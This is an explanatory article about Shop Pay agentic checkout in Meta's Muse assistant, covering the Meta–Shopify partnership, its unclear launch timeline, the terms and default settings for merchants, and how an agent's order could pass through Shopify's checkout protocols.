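# Shop Pay agentic checkout in Meta's Muse assistant

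## Muse, Shopify and Shop Pay

Shop Pay agentic checkout lets Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, buy goods from stores that run on Shopify's software. When a user asks Muse for a product, Muse orders it from one of those stores with the card and delivery address the user has saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, describes the arrangement as a partnership that takes Muse from giving product information to handling the purchase.

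Besides the buyer, a Shop Pay purchase through Muse involves Meta, which operates the agent, Shopify, which operates the checkout, and the merchant, which sells the item. Muse and Shop Pay work without each other. Shoppers used Shop Pay for years before Muse existed, and Muse launched without it. Meta's September 2026 launch post, *Introducing Muse*, lists Shop Pay as "coming soon" and names Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, as the way to pay in the meantime.

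### Muse

Muse carries out tasks for its user, whereas an ordinary chatbot mostly answers questions. People write to it as they would to a contact in a messaging app. They can request a single job, such as sending an email or booking a trip, or give it a long-running goal, for which Muse makes a plan and carries it out. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval, for instance before it buys anything.

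Muse also remembers what the user has told it and can make suggestions unprompted. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Users can name their agent, give it an avatar and change how it communicates. The app has a tab for long-running goals and a log of everything the agent has done, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*.

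The agent runs on Muse Spark, which Meta called its most capable model when it launched Muse. Meta didn't give a version number in its launch post, but the most likely version is Muse Spark 1.3, which it had released six days earlier. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang says the update helps pave the way for products such as personal agents.

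Muse runs in Meta's cloud, not on the user's phone. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a software-based computer on Meta's servers that no other user's agent can reach. Meta calls it Muse Secure VM. It holds the user's data and the logins for any service the user connects, and a separate Meta agent, Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends from it to the internet. The machine has a web browser, a file system and a terminal for typing commands, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). The browser matters most for shopping because it lets Muse open the websites of stores that have no arrangement with Meta. The user can watch the browser as Muse uses it.

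TechRepublic cites *WIRED* reporting that Meta acknowledges it could technically access the dedicated machine, although company policy forbids its staff to look at users' Muse data. At launch, Meta planned to release a version called Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds.

Muse has a free tier, and at launch Meta also offered two subscriptions for heavier use, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Wang says that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that the subscriptions help cover computing costs. Muse had no ads at launch, but Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as a source of revenue. These statements don't establish whether Meta earns money when Muse places an order through Shop Pay.

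Users can reach Muse through its iOS and Android app, on the web at muse.ai, or inside WhatsApp. Meta also plans to bring it to its AI glasses. Muse launched first in the United States and was available in Canada by October. It launched in Japan on 23 October, its first launch outside North America according to AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026). A month later, Levytam's *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (2026) reported that Muse was available in the UK, with support for local retailers. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

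Muse's launch in a country does not mean that every payment method is available there. For example, when Stripe announced Link in Muse, it offered the connection to US consumers.

About six weeks after launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from a few weeks after launch, reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Neither figure measures how many people shop with Muse.

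### Shopify

Shopify sells software that other businesses use to run their stores. A merchant pays for a plan, opens a website under its own name and sells its own goods there, setting the prices and filling the orders. Shopify supplies the store's pages and checkout, often processes its payments, and also makes tills for physical shops. A shopper who buys from two of these stores may never notice that both run on Shopify.

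Shopify runs shops for millions of businesses. *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through it between July and September 2026. That total includes shipping, duties and value-added tax, and leaves out refunds. Shopify runs the checkout but is not the seller, and its own revenue for the quarter was $3.7 billion, about 3% of the merchants' sales.

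Shopify appeals to makers of shopping agents because so many separate stores share one checkout system. An agent that can exchange orders with that system does not have to learn the layout of each store's website. Shopify also keeps its merchants' products in a structured database, Shopify Catalog, which agents can search. Shopify's merchants received 3.3 times as many orders from AI searches in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before, though Rijo notes that Shopify called the starting point small and gave no figure for it. That growth covers AI services in general, and Muse had been public for only the last three weeks of the quarter.

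### Shop Pay

Shopify is the name of both the company and the software that merchants use. Shop is its app for shoppers, and a shopper's account there is called a Shop account. Shop Pay is the checkout service, which uses the cards, other payment options and addresses in that account. Together, these make up the shopper's Shop wallet.

Shoppers usually see Shop Pay as a button at an online store's checkout. The first time they use it, they enter their card and address details and agree to save them. Those details are then available at any Shopify checkout where the merchant has turned on Shop Pay, including stores the shopper has never visited, which is the main difference from an account with a single retailer.

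On a later purchase, the shopper chooses Shop Pay and, if necessary, confirms their identity. Shopify's *Using Shop Pay* describes several ways to do this. Shoppers with the Shop app get a prompt there. Others can use a passkey or enter a six-digit code sent by text message or email. A passkey is a login stored on a phone or computer and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. A shopper who returns to the same store on the same device can skip the identity check.

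Shop Pay then opens an order review page with the last-used payment method selected. The shopper can change it under "Pay another way" and completes the purchase with one tap, without typing a card number or address.

Besides bank cards, Shop Pay accepts local methods such as iDEAL in the Netherlands, Swish in Sweden and Alipay, as well as the digital currency USDC, depending on the market and the merchant. Some buyers can also pay in instalments. In Germany, Shop Pay accepts only cards. It does not accept PayPal anywhere, even at stores whose standard checkout does. These rules apply to people using a store's own checkout, and Muse may not support the same methods.

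In *Your products optimized for AI*, a June 2026 catalogue of new features for merchants, Shopify says that businesses offering Shop Pay gain access to more than 250 million shoppers. The catalogue does not give the number who pay with Shop Pay in a given month. Shopify's figure is many times the number of people who have set up Muse, so a large share of Muse's users may already have a Shop wallet, although neither company has published the overlap.

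Businesses whose online stores do not run on Shopify can also offer Shop Pay. Albu describes the Muse partnership as covering stores on Shopify's platform, so a Shop Pay button on another website does not mean that Muse can use it.

In an ordinary Shop Pay purchase, a person proves their identity and then reviews the order before paying. An agent that pays from the same wallet needs a substitute for both steps, as well as a way to reach the checkout.

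### Three ways an agent can help someone buy

Suppose a user asks for waterproof walking boots in a certain size for under $150. An agent can recommend a pair, operate the store's web pages, or exchange structured messages with the store's checkout.

Recommending is the oldest and simplest kind of help. The agent searches, compares and returns a link, and the user goes to the merchant's website to buy the boots. The agent needs no payment details, and the merchant deals with a human customer as usual. A mistake by the agent does little harm, since the user sees the product page before paying. But the user still has to do the tedious work of checking out, which at an unfamiliar store can mean typing a card number and an address on a phone.

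An agent that operates web pages takes over that part as well. It opens the store's site in a browser, picks the size, puts the boots in the basket and fills in the checkout form. The main advantage is that it works with almost any store that has a website, and the merchant doesn't have to prepare anything. The drawback is that the agent must interpret pages designed for people, so a pop-up or a redesigned form can stop it.

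Merchants also have reason to dislike agents that type card details into a form. PPC Land quotes Brent W Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, as saying that such an agent "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years." A merchant who blocks bots to keep out fraudsters and scrapers will also block some paying customers' agents.

With structured messages, the agent does not have to use the store's web page. It sends the store's checkout system a message that identifies the boots, the size and the delivery address, and the system returns the total, the delivery options and a request for any details still missing. Each piece of information has a fixed place and meaning, so the agent does not have to guess which box on the screen is for the postcode. The merchant's system can also detect that the request comes from an agent. This method works only where the store's software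 supports it and the merchant allows it. Shopify can supply the software for a great many merchants at once, which makes it a useful partner for Meta.

Agentic checkout is a checkout that an AI agent carries out for a buyer. This includes filling in a store's web pages and exchanging structured messages with its checkout, but not recommending a product. Direct checkout is a purchase that the buyer completes inside the AI service, without visiting the merchant's website. If Muse buys the boots by working through the store's pages in its own browser, the checkout is agentic but not direct, because the sale still takes place on the merchant's site.

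Direct checkout with Shop Pay existed before Muse. In June 2026, Shopify was offering it in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, where customers can buy in the chat. Merchants choose separately whether to let Meta's services show their products and whether to allow direct checkout there, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*.

Muse appears able to help in all three ways. The best evidence comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the Muse app's code and published an analysis about three hours after the launch. PPC Land reports that he found one checkout mode that controls a browser and types card details into the merchant's form, a second for Shopify stores, and a third for sites that use Stripe. The user can decline all three and go to the merchant's website instead.

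The Shopify mode exchanges structured data. Kaziukėnas thought this was "most likely" Shop Pay running over the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for messages between shopping agents and merchants, but Meta's launch post does not name the protocol. Code like this is good evidence of what Meta had built by 8 September, but weaker evidence of what users could do that day, when Meta still listed Shop Pay as coming.

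Kaziukėnas also concluded that Muse picks its method based on what the merchant's systems support. The same request for boots could therefore lead to a structured order at a Shopify store and slow form-filling at another store in the same search results.

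## What was announced, and when Muse users get it

It is unclear whether Muse users in the United States can pay with Shop Pay today, as no confirmation of a launch had surfaced by early December 2026. The most recent dated statement about the feature is from 1 October, when Kitson (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that the agent would "soon" place orders at stores that use Shopify. Kitson credits the trade publication Emerce for the story, so the "soon" may date from some days earlier.

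The companies' third-quarter results don't establish whether or when Muse users got Shop Pay. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) covers Meta's results of 21 October, including Mark Zuckerberg's count of Muse accounts, but doesn't mention Shop Pay. Shopify's sales figures, published on 3 November, end in September, so they can't show whether Shop Pay worked in Muse later in the autumn. Rijo quotes Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, on building commerce into "every surface, every agent", but the quote is too general to show when any one feature launched.

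US users can pay with Link instead. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, according to Stripe. For other businesses, Link gives Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the user has approved. Because such a card can be used in an ordinary checkout form, Muse may be able to buy from some Shopify stores without Shop Pay. A user's report that Muse bought something from a Shopify store therefore doesn't show that Shop Pay works in Muse.

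### Plans before the launch

Meta and Shopify both mentioned a shared checkout in spring 2026, months before Muse came out. On 24 March, Shopify announced Agentic Storefronts, the settings and terms under which merchants' products appear in AI services. In *Shopify Turns Chatbots Into Storefronts*, a blog post for the software vendor Dapta, Neal writes that merchants could sell through ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and two Google services, and that selling through Meta would follow, with Shop Pay checkout.

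The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms* similarly reports that Shopify indicated the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) would power one-tap purchases in "certain Meta experiences". That phrase could refer to shopping on Instagram or Facebook as easily as to a personal agent, so it shows that Shopify was planning a checkout for Meta, but not that it had promised one for Muse.

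PPC Land reports that Meta joined the UCP Tech Council, which steers the protocol, on 24 April. This gave Meta a say in the standard that Shopify had named for its checkout, but did not commit Meta to using it in any particular product. Amazon joined the same day but blocked Muse from its store in September, so membership is poor evidence of which agents and stores will work together.

Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 7 July, includes an addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement alongside terms for Google and Microsoft Copilot. Participating merchants accept Meta's addendum wherever the Meta channel is switched on. The terms for selling through Meta were therefore in place two months before anyone outside Meta could use Muse.

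### The two posts of 8 September

Meta and Shopify each published a post on the day Muse launched, but the posts differ on whether Shop Pay was already available in the app. Meta wrote that Shop Pay was "coming soon as another way to pay". Shopify described it as available, according to Vaizle, which pointed out the contradiction the next day.

RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* summarises Shopify's post more loosely, as describing a shopping flow in which Muse searches Shopify Catalog and supports purchases in the app with Shop Pay. If this summary is the more accurate one, the conflict may be mostly a matter of wording, since companies often describe a new product in the present tense before everyone has all of it. Vaizle's account makes the conflict harder to explain this way.

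One possible explanation is that the product catalogue went live before payment did. There is good evidence that the catalogue was live. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reports that a default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. Kaziukėnas, who inspected the app's code that day, found that Muse could take products from Shopify Catalog as well as from the open web.

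Shopify had also followed this order with Copilot. In the spring, thousands of its merchants were active there while Shop Pay was still due "in the near term", according to The Paypers. By June, Copilot users could check out in the chat. A similar gap at Meta would be unsurprising. But a live catalogue explains only why Shopify had something to announce on 8 September, not why it included Shop Pay in the announcement.

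Alternatively, the release may have been staged, with a few users or merchants getting Shop Pay on the first day and the rest having to wait. The Shopify checkout mode that Kaziukėnas found in the code fits this. Two weeks later, Albu said the companies had given no timeline for when the feature would reach "all Muse users", which could mean that some already had it. Neither is strong evidence. PPC Land does not report that Kaziukėnas completed an order through the Shopify mode, and Meta wrote "coming soon" without mentioning an early group.

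Shopify may also have been describing availability to merchants, who are its customers, while Meta was describing availability to Muse users. Vaizle reports that from 8 September merchants could find Meta in their Shopify settings and choose whether to allow direct checkout there. A merchant could therefore have turned on a checkout that no Muse user could reach yet. Both posts would then be accurate, but this is an inference, and neither company appears to have explained the discrepancy.

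The evidence isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be true. Meta's post is the better guide to what Muse could do on 8 September, because Meta decides which payment methods its agent offers.

### Lütke's announcement and the weeks after it

On 21 September, a day after Amazon's block, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced agentic checkout in Muse "on all Shopify stores". Much of the coverage compared the two companies' responses to Muse.

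Reporters differed on whether the feature Lütke described already worked. Albu wrote that Muse users "will be able to" complete purchases at Shopify stores, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*, also used the future tense. Holloway (2026), in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*, reported that Shopify's shares rose 8% and wrote as if Muse already had the feature.

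Lütke's announcement casts some doubt on the idea that Shop Pay had been generally available in Muse since 8 September, because he would then have had little left to announce. It may have marked the launch, or an expansion from some stores to all of them. It may also have been a public commitment to a feature that was still on its way, which would fit Kitson's "soon". "All" is too broad, since Shopify's conditions for direct checkout on Meta exclude some stores and several kinds of product.

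A week later, on 28 September, Shopify opened its checkout to AI agents that work inside a shopper's own web browser. This change is easy to confuse with Shop Pay checkout in Muse, but it is separate. Browser agents could already search a store and fill a cart. According to McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, they can now read the checkout, change the address or delivery option, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. The change reached every Shopify store, and merchants didn't have to do anything.

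That change lets an agent operate a store's ordinary checkout page through purpose-built tools. It is not a launch of Shop Pay in Muse. Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, not on the shopper's device, and Meta has not said whether Muse uses the new tools. If it does, Shopify stores might be easier for Muse to use even while Shop Pay is unavailable. News from October that "AI agents can now check out on Shopify" may therefore refer to the browser change and not to Muse.

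### Countries and devices

The companies have tied the feature only to the United States. Vaizle, citing Shopify's documentation, reported in September that direct checkout on Meta was open only to US customers buying from merchants that sell to the US. Muse has since become available in other countries, but no announcement extends Shop Pay in Muse to them.

Shop Pay already works in several of those countries. A shopper in London can have both a Muse account and a Shop wallet but can't use them together. The US limit applies only to the arrangement with Meta, so Shopify could lift it without first bringing Shop Pay to a new country. Neither company has given a date for doing so.

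It is also unclear whether Shop Pay checkout will work outside the Muse app. Vaizle and RetailBoss both describe Shopify's announcement as covering purchases in the app, which could be a deliberate limit or just the simplest way to describe the product. If it is a limit, a user who asks for boots in WhatsApp might have to open the Muse app to pay with Shop Pay.

Meta made no such distinction when it listed Shop Pay as coming soon, and it did not say Shop Pay would require a paid subscription. It also hasn't said whether people will be able to pay when they use Muse on Meta's AI glasses.

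### The terms of the deal

Meta and Shopify have not published the financial terms of their partnership. On 16 September, Ehsan (2026) argued in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* that Shopify's role as intermediary in these sales could bring its merchants a windfall or slowly erode their power, depending on the undisclosed terms. The companies had still not disclosed them when Albu wrote about the partnership six days later, after Lütke's announcement.

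The most important missing term is whether Meta receives a share of each sale. Meta could charge a commission, as many marketplaces do, or Shopify could pay Meta for sending it buyers. Neither company may be paying the other, since Meta gets a more useful agent and Shopify gets more orders. Meta's interest in earning revenue from commerce makes a commission plausible but is not evidence that one exists.

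Merchants paid the standard payment-processing fees for direct checkout on Meta in September and no additional selling fee, according to Vaizle. If Meta was taking a cut then, Shopify was not passing it on to merchants as a separate charge. That could change without public notice, because Shopify's July terms say it may charge a fee on sales through certain AI services, and it lists the amounts in each merchant's account settings, which the public can't see.

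The same terms allow merchants and AI services to work with Shopify's competitors. They don't show whether Meta and Shopify's own contract includes any exclusive commitments, but Muse also uses Link, so Shop Pay will not be its only payment method. The terms also allow Meta to stop providing its part of the service at any time without notifying merchants.

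## Which Shopify products Muse can buy, and on what terms for merchants

Muse can buy a product through Shopify's direct checkout only if the product is in Shopify Catalog, the merchant shares it with Meta and allows direct checkout there, and Shopify supports that kind of product. Sharing with Meta and direct checkout are both on by default, so a store may be participating without its owner having done anything.

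Shopify calls each AI service a channel, and most of its published rules apply to all channels. Vaizle's summary of Shopify's documentation from 9 September is the main source for the rules specific to Meta's channel, which supplies Muse.

### How a product gets into Muse's results

Shopify Catalog holds each product's title, description, images, price, availability and options, such as size and colour. Products that meet Shopify's requirements enter it automatically. Merchants can't opt out of the Catalog itself, according to Shopify's help page *Shopify Catalog*.

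The Paypers reports that brands on other platforms can also add their products to the Catalog through a separate Agentic plan, without moving their stores to Shopify. Muse might therefore find these products, but that doesn't mean it could pay for them with Shop Pay.

*Introducing Shopify Agentic Storefronts* (Shopify, 2025) explains that the Catalog combines a product's sizes and colours, which Shopify calls variants, and clusters identical items. Without this, a walking boot that one shop sells in ten sizes and two colours, and a dozen other shops also stock, could clutter the results. Shoppers see fewer duplicates, but merchants who sell the same boot may end up competing for one place in the results.

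Merchants who list each colour as a separate product can combine these products into one listing. They do this by setting the Catalog to match products by title, tag or a custom data field, according to *Customizing your product data for Shopify Catalog*. If two products have the same combination of options, such as brown in size 9, Shopify can't group them and flags them for the merchant to review. A group can usually hold up to 10,000 products.

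Merchants can also choose which text the Catalog uses for a product's title and description, so Muse may receive a different description from the one on the store's page. They can choose the list price too. If boots cost $140 and the merchant has entered a "compare-at" price of $180, the Catalog can give agents $180 as the list price, and an agent might then show it crossed out beside the current price.

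The Catalog draws on the store's own records, so prices and stock stay current and the merchant doesn't have to maintain a separate product file for each AI service. Shopify's developer changelog describes the price, options and availability data as real-time. An agent that relies on an old copy of a web page could recommend boots that have sold out.

Shopify's *Selling everything, everywhere, all at once* (2026) reports that AI searches using the Catalog lead to purchases at twice the rate of searches using data scraped from websites. The post doesn't explain how Shopify made the comparison. Part of the difference could come from the AI services or their users.

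PPC Land reports that Kaziukėnas, who inspected Muse's code, described the Catalog as exact and universal, and web browsing as slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere. The Catalog isn't strictly universal, since it contains only the products that Shopify accepts. Muse has both methods, so products missing from the Catalog can still appear in its results.

A product's inclusion in the Catalog doesn't guarantee that Muse will recommend it. Shopify supplies the data, and each AI service decides the final ranking and wording. Merchants can preview a Catalog search in their Shopify settings, but Vaizle notes that AI services can reorder the results. A product that comes first in the preview could appear lower in Muse or not at all.

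### Two settings, both on by default

Merchants set Catalog access and direct checkout separately for each channel on the Agentic page of their Shopify dashboard. Shopify announced the page in May, in *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026).

The "Allow Shopify to manage for me" option is on by default. It activates supported channels and, where available, direct checkout. It also adds new channels as they come online, according to Fudge's *Shopify Updates May 2026* (2026). This is how eligible products reached Meta on the day Muse launched. A merchant who wants to set each channel separately has to turn the option off first.

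If a merchant keeps Catalog access on but turns direct checkout off, Muse can still show the merchant's products, and users have to pay on the merchant's website. Shopify stores already work this way in ChatGPT, according to Promo OS.

If a merchant turns off Catalog access for Meta, Meta stops receiving structured data from that merchant's store. The products stay in the Catalog for other uses, including the Shop app, and Muse may still find them on the open web.

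Neither setting necessarily keeps Muse from placing an order. Muse doesn't need the Meta channel to fill in a store's ordinary checkout form. The checkout tools that Shopify gave browser-based agents in late September don't depend on the channel either, and McSaveney points out that Shopify's documentation describes no way for merchants to turn those tools off.

The default has drawn criticism. TIC's en la Web's *Shopify mete tu catálogo en Muse de Meta sin pedir permiso* ("Shopify puts your catalogue in Meta's Muse without asking permission", 2026) argues that most merchants don't open advanced settings until something goes wrong. Shopify presents the default as a benefit to merchants. When it introduced Agentic Storefronts, Lütke said the company was making every store "agent-ready by default", which saves small businesses from connecting to each AI service themselves.

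The critics' objection to the contract is stronger. Under Shopify's terms for Agentic Storefronts, a merchant who keeps participating after Shopify adds a channel also accepts that channel's terms. With the default on, a merchant could be bound by Meta's seller terms without ever opening the Agentic page. Shopify is not a party to those terms, and merchants are responsible for switching off any channel they don't want.

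### What "all Shopify stores" leaves out

In September, a merchant had to sell to the US, the only country where customers could use direct checkout on Meta, and meet Shopify's eligibility requirements. Shopify can decide "in its sole discretion" whether a store qualifies, and Meta may add its own requirements.

Shopify also excluded four kinds of product:

- subscriptions, such as a monthly bag of coffee
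- bundles, in which several products sell as one
- customizable products, such as a ring with an engraving
- products that a merchant sells only to other businesses

Direct checkout in AI services has further limits, but these may not all apply to Meta. Zectox, a personal blog that summarises Shopify's help pages, and Klaviyo's *What is an agentic storefront* both report that digital products are also excluded and that customers can't choose local delivery, in-store collection or pickup points. Vaizle's list for Meta includes none of these limits, perhaps because Meta's rules differ or because the summary is short.

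The limit on bundles keeps some merchants out of much of the channel. In *Variant Bundles or Combined Listing Inclusion in Agentic Commerce*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, ChrisBradley wrote that their business uses "a fair amount of bundles" and couldn't take up the Meta feature. They wanted Shopify to let a channel treat a bundle as one product and return an order for the whole bundle, and noted that bundles already work in Shop. A Shopify employee replied that other merchants had raised the problem, but couldn't confirm when or whether Shopify would support bundles.

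These limits make Lütke's promise of agentic checkout "on all Shopify stores" hard to take literally. Hutchinson repeated it as a statement that Muse would be able to buy from all of them. Under the September rules, Muse couldn't use direct checkout to buy anything from a store that sells only coffee subscriptions, or from a Berlin store that doesn't ship to the US.

Lütke may have meant that the feature would cover every eligible store without an application, which fits the default settings. Shopify may instead have loosened the rules in the 12 days between Vaizle's summary and the announcement. Or Lütke may have been counting orders that Muse places through a store's ordinary web pages, where the limits on direct checkout don't apply. The first explanation is the most likely, because it requires no change that Shopify hasn't announced.

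### Who the seller is, and what Meta may change

When Muse orders a product for a customer, the shop that sells it is the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. The customer orders inside Meta's service, but under Shopify's terms the transaction goes through the merchant's own store. The shop must deliver the product and handle any problems the customer has with the order.

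Under Shopify's terms, if the company added an extra selling fee to merchants' existing charges, it could waive or discount that fee for a trial period. A merchant who left the channel after the trial and later returned would not get another trial. If a customer got a refund, Shopify would return the corresponding part of the extra fee to the merchant but keep the ordinary processing fee.

Shopify's management has said "There's no new fees" on purchases through agents, but Ehsan points out that the remark covered Shopify's own services for agents, not its arrangement with Meta. The remark is therefore weaker evidence about Muse than the fact that Meta's channel had no extra selling fee in September.

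The terms allow an AI service such as Meta's to restyle Shopify's checkout to match its own interface, even where this overrides the merchant's branding. The payment methods, delivery options and marketing opt-in box may also differ from those in the merchant's store. Zectox reports that many components merchants add to their checkouts, including trust badges and offers of extra products, may not appear in AI services. A merchant who needs one of these components has to decide whether to turn the channel off.

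Shopify's marketing describes the arrangement more favorably than the terms do. In its 2025 launch post, Shopify promised merchants their "complete brand and checkout experience" inside AI conversations. In June 2026 it told them that any service built on the Universal Commerce Protocol would incorporate their checkout rules, discounts and customizations. The terms are more reliable because merchants have to accept them, but they establish only what Meta may do, not what the checkout in Muse looks like.

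Merchants also give up some control over their product text and images. They let Shopify give AI companies the right to copy, analyse and index this material and to create new works from it. The AI companies keep these rights even if the merchant later leaves Agentic Storefronts. Shugert's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts May 2026* (2026) reports that in May Shopify expanded what its AI partners could do with product data. Turning off the Meta channel therefore stops new sales there but doesn't withdraw permission for material Meta has already received.

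### Who keeps the customer

In *Agentic shopping*, Shopify tells merchants that they keep the customer relationship. It says that orders arrive in their dashboard as usual and that they can add buyers to their email lists, recommend products and offer rewards.

This is easier if customers are asked at checkout to agree to marketing. Under the terms, that request may be missing or different, so a merchant may have to ask after the sale. Klaviyo, which sells marketing software, suggests introducing the business in the messages that follow an order, because someone who bought through an agent may never have seen the store.

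The merchant's privacy policy and Meta's both apply to the purchase, and Shopify's terms don't limit what Meta may do with information it collects directly from the user. The merchant makes the sale, but Meta keeps its own relationship with the shopper. Someone who asked Muse for boots in October may ask it for a waterproof jacket in November, and Muse could recommend another store.

### Measuring sales without a store visit

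Google Analytics and custom browser pixels don't run in Meta's direct checkout. A pixel is code that runs when a visitor's browser loads a page and reports what the visitor does there, for example to measure whether an advertisement led to a sale. Custom pixels run in isolated frames within the page, according to *Checkout Extensibility Upgrade AMA*, a discussion on Shopify's community forum. When someone buys in Muse without opening the store's website, no store page loads, so the code doesn't run.

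Shopify instead sends server-to-server events, which bypass the shopper's browser, when a checkout starts and when it completes. Merchants can use these events to calculate how many shoppers abandoned checkout, but the events don't show which other products those shoppers considered or how long they spent deciding.

Shopify attributes the orders to Meta in the merchant's dashboard. The performance report combines direct-checkout orders with orders from people who followed a link to the store, so dividing orders by visits can overstate the share of visitors who buy. If Meta sends 200 visitors to a store and 10 of them buy, while 40 other people buy through direct checkout, the report would show 50 orders and 200 visits. That works out to 25%, but only 5% of the visitors bought anything.

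Merchants have a harder time telling what led a shopper to ask for the product. Ehsan argues that they can't tag a purchase made without visiting a product page the way they tag a visit from a paid search ad. An ad the shopper saw a week earlier might have contributed to an order from Muse, and a merchant who can't detect that may cut spending on useful advertising.

Shopify offers a partial substitute for the lost browsing data. In June it introduced a report of the most common AI searches in a merchant's product category, including searches in which the merchant's products don't appear. The report could show a boot shop that people are asking for wide fittings, but not how a particular customer reached a decision.

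### More orders, fewer visits

The case for joining the channel is that AI services bring merchants customers they would not otherwise reach. Shopify's *How agentic commerce works* reports that orders from AI searches increased nearly thirteenfold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that new buyers were ordering through AI channels at nearly twice the rate of other channels. Omnilux, which sells red light therapy masks, reported that AI channels brought in 3.2% of its revenue in March. The bedding brand Cozy Earth said its revenue from them was 20 times what it had been a year earlier.

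The Omnilux figure is the more useful of the two, because a twentyfold increase can still be small. Shopify chose both examples to promote its services, and all these results predate Muse.

They also don't show how many of the orders were additional. Shopify argues that AI adds to merchants' traffic, and notes that visits from traditional search grew 1.3-fold over two years while AI traffic was rising, according to Ehsan. This is some evidence against a wholesale shift from search to AI. But the total for all stores could grow even if many of a particular shop's customers moved from its website to an agent.

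Ehsan's main worry is that merchants will still make sales but lose visits to their websites. Someone who visits a store's website for boots may also notice socks and waterproofing spray, and the merchant can learn from what they look at. In Muse, the same person may see only the boots. The loss will be small for a shop whose customers usually buy one thing, and larger for a shop that earns much of its profit from extras.

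Buying inside an AI service may also put some shoppers off. eCommerce Fastlane's *Stripe Sessions 2026* (2026) reports that Walmart's checkout in ChatGPT converted three times worse than its own website. This may be partly because people who go straight to Walmart's site are readier to buy. The comparison also involves a different retailer and AI service, so it is only weak evidence about Muse.

A merchant who is concerned about this can leave Catalog access on and turn direct checkout off. Muse can still recommend the boots, and the customer visits the store to buy them. However, Shugert reports that several major AI platforms have signalled they may recommend a merchant's products less often if the merchant opts out of direct checkout. There is no evidence so far that Meta does this in Muse, but merchants will find it hard to check because Meta controls the ranking.

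## How a request becomes a completed order

Muse searches Shopify Catalog, asks the user before it buys anything, and then places the order. Kitson describes the same progression, from finding a product to ordering it for the user. Meta and Shopify don't appear to have published the steps between these.

Shopify publishes detailed instructions for developers who want their AI agents to buy from its merchants. These instructions apply to agents in general, so they show how a Muse purchase could work, but Meta may have built something different.

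In a hypothetical order, a user asks an agent for "running shoes, size 9, under $120", and the agent finds a pair for $89.00. Delivery costs $6.00 and tax comes to $7.12, so the user pays $102.12. The agent and the store exchange prices in cents, so the total appears in their messages as 10212.

### Shop MCP and direct use of UCP

Developers can connect an agent to Shopify's merchants through Shop MCP, a service Shopify hosts, or directly through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for messages between agents and merchants.

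Shopify and Google developed UCP, which *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, January 2026) presents as a common language for shopping services, businesses and payment providers. Merchants outside Shopify can use it too, so an agent doesn't need a different connection for each store.

The MCP in Shop MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* recommends Shop MCP for most agents. The service covers product search, carts, checkout and order history, and developers don't need an API key to use it. If the buyer signs in with Shop, the agent can complete the checkout once the buyer has confirmed the total and chosen a payment method. Otherwise, the buyer pays on the merchant's page. Shopify's *Shop MCP* describes an earlier version that only found products and returned purchase links, so older accounts of the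 service may leave out checkout.

A company that uses UCP directly can identify buyers through its own accounts, without asking them to connect a Shop account, but it has to manage their consent and track their orders itself. It also needs Shopify's permission before its agent can complete a purchase.

No source shows which of these options Muse uses. Kaziukėnas, who inspected the app's code at launch, thought its Shopify mode most likely ran over the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). The UCP website also lists Meta among the companies developing the standard. But this evidence fits both options, because Shopify builds its own MCP tools on UCP. Meta could also have a private arrangement that differs from both.

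Muse probably doesn't use the Shop skill, which connects personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes to a buyer's Shop account. Shop allows the skill only for personal use and forbids developers from building commercial products with it.

### From search to cart

A search request contains the user's words and can include a delivery country and a price range. For the shoes, the agent might search for "running shoes" that ship to the US and cost no more than 12000 cents. It gets back a list of products with prices, sizes and colours. Shopify's *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP* demonstrates a similar search for a sweater.

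The price limit applies only to the product. A pair at $118 would meet the limit but cost more than $120 after delivery and tax, so the agent has to check the user's budget again when it has a final total. The example order, at $102.12, is within budget.

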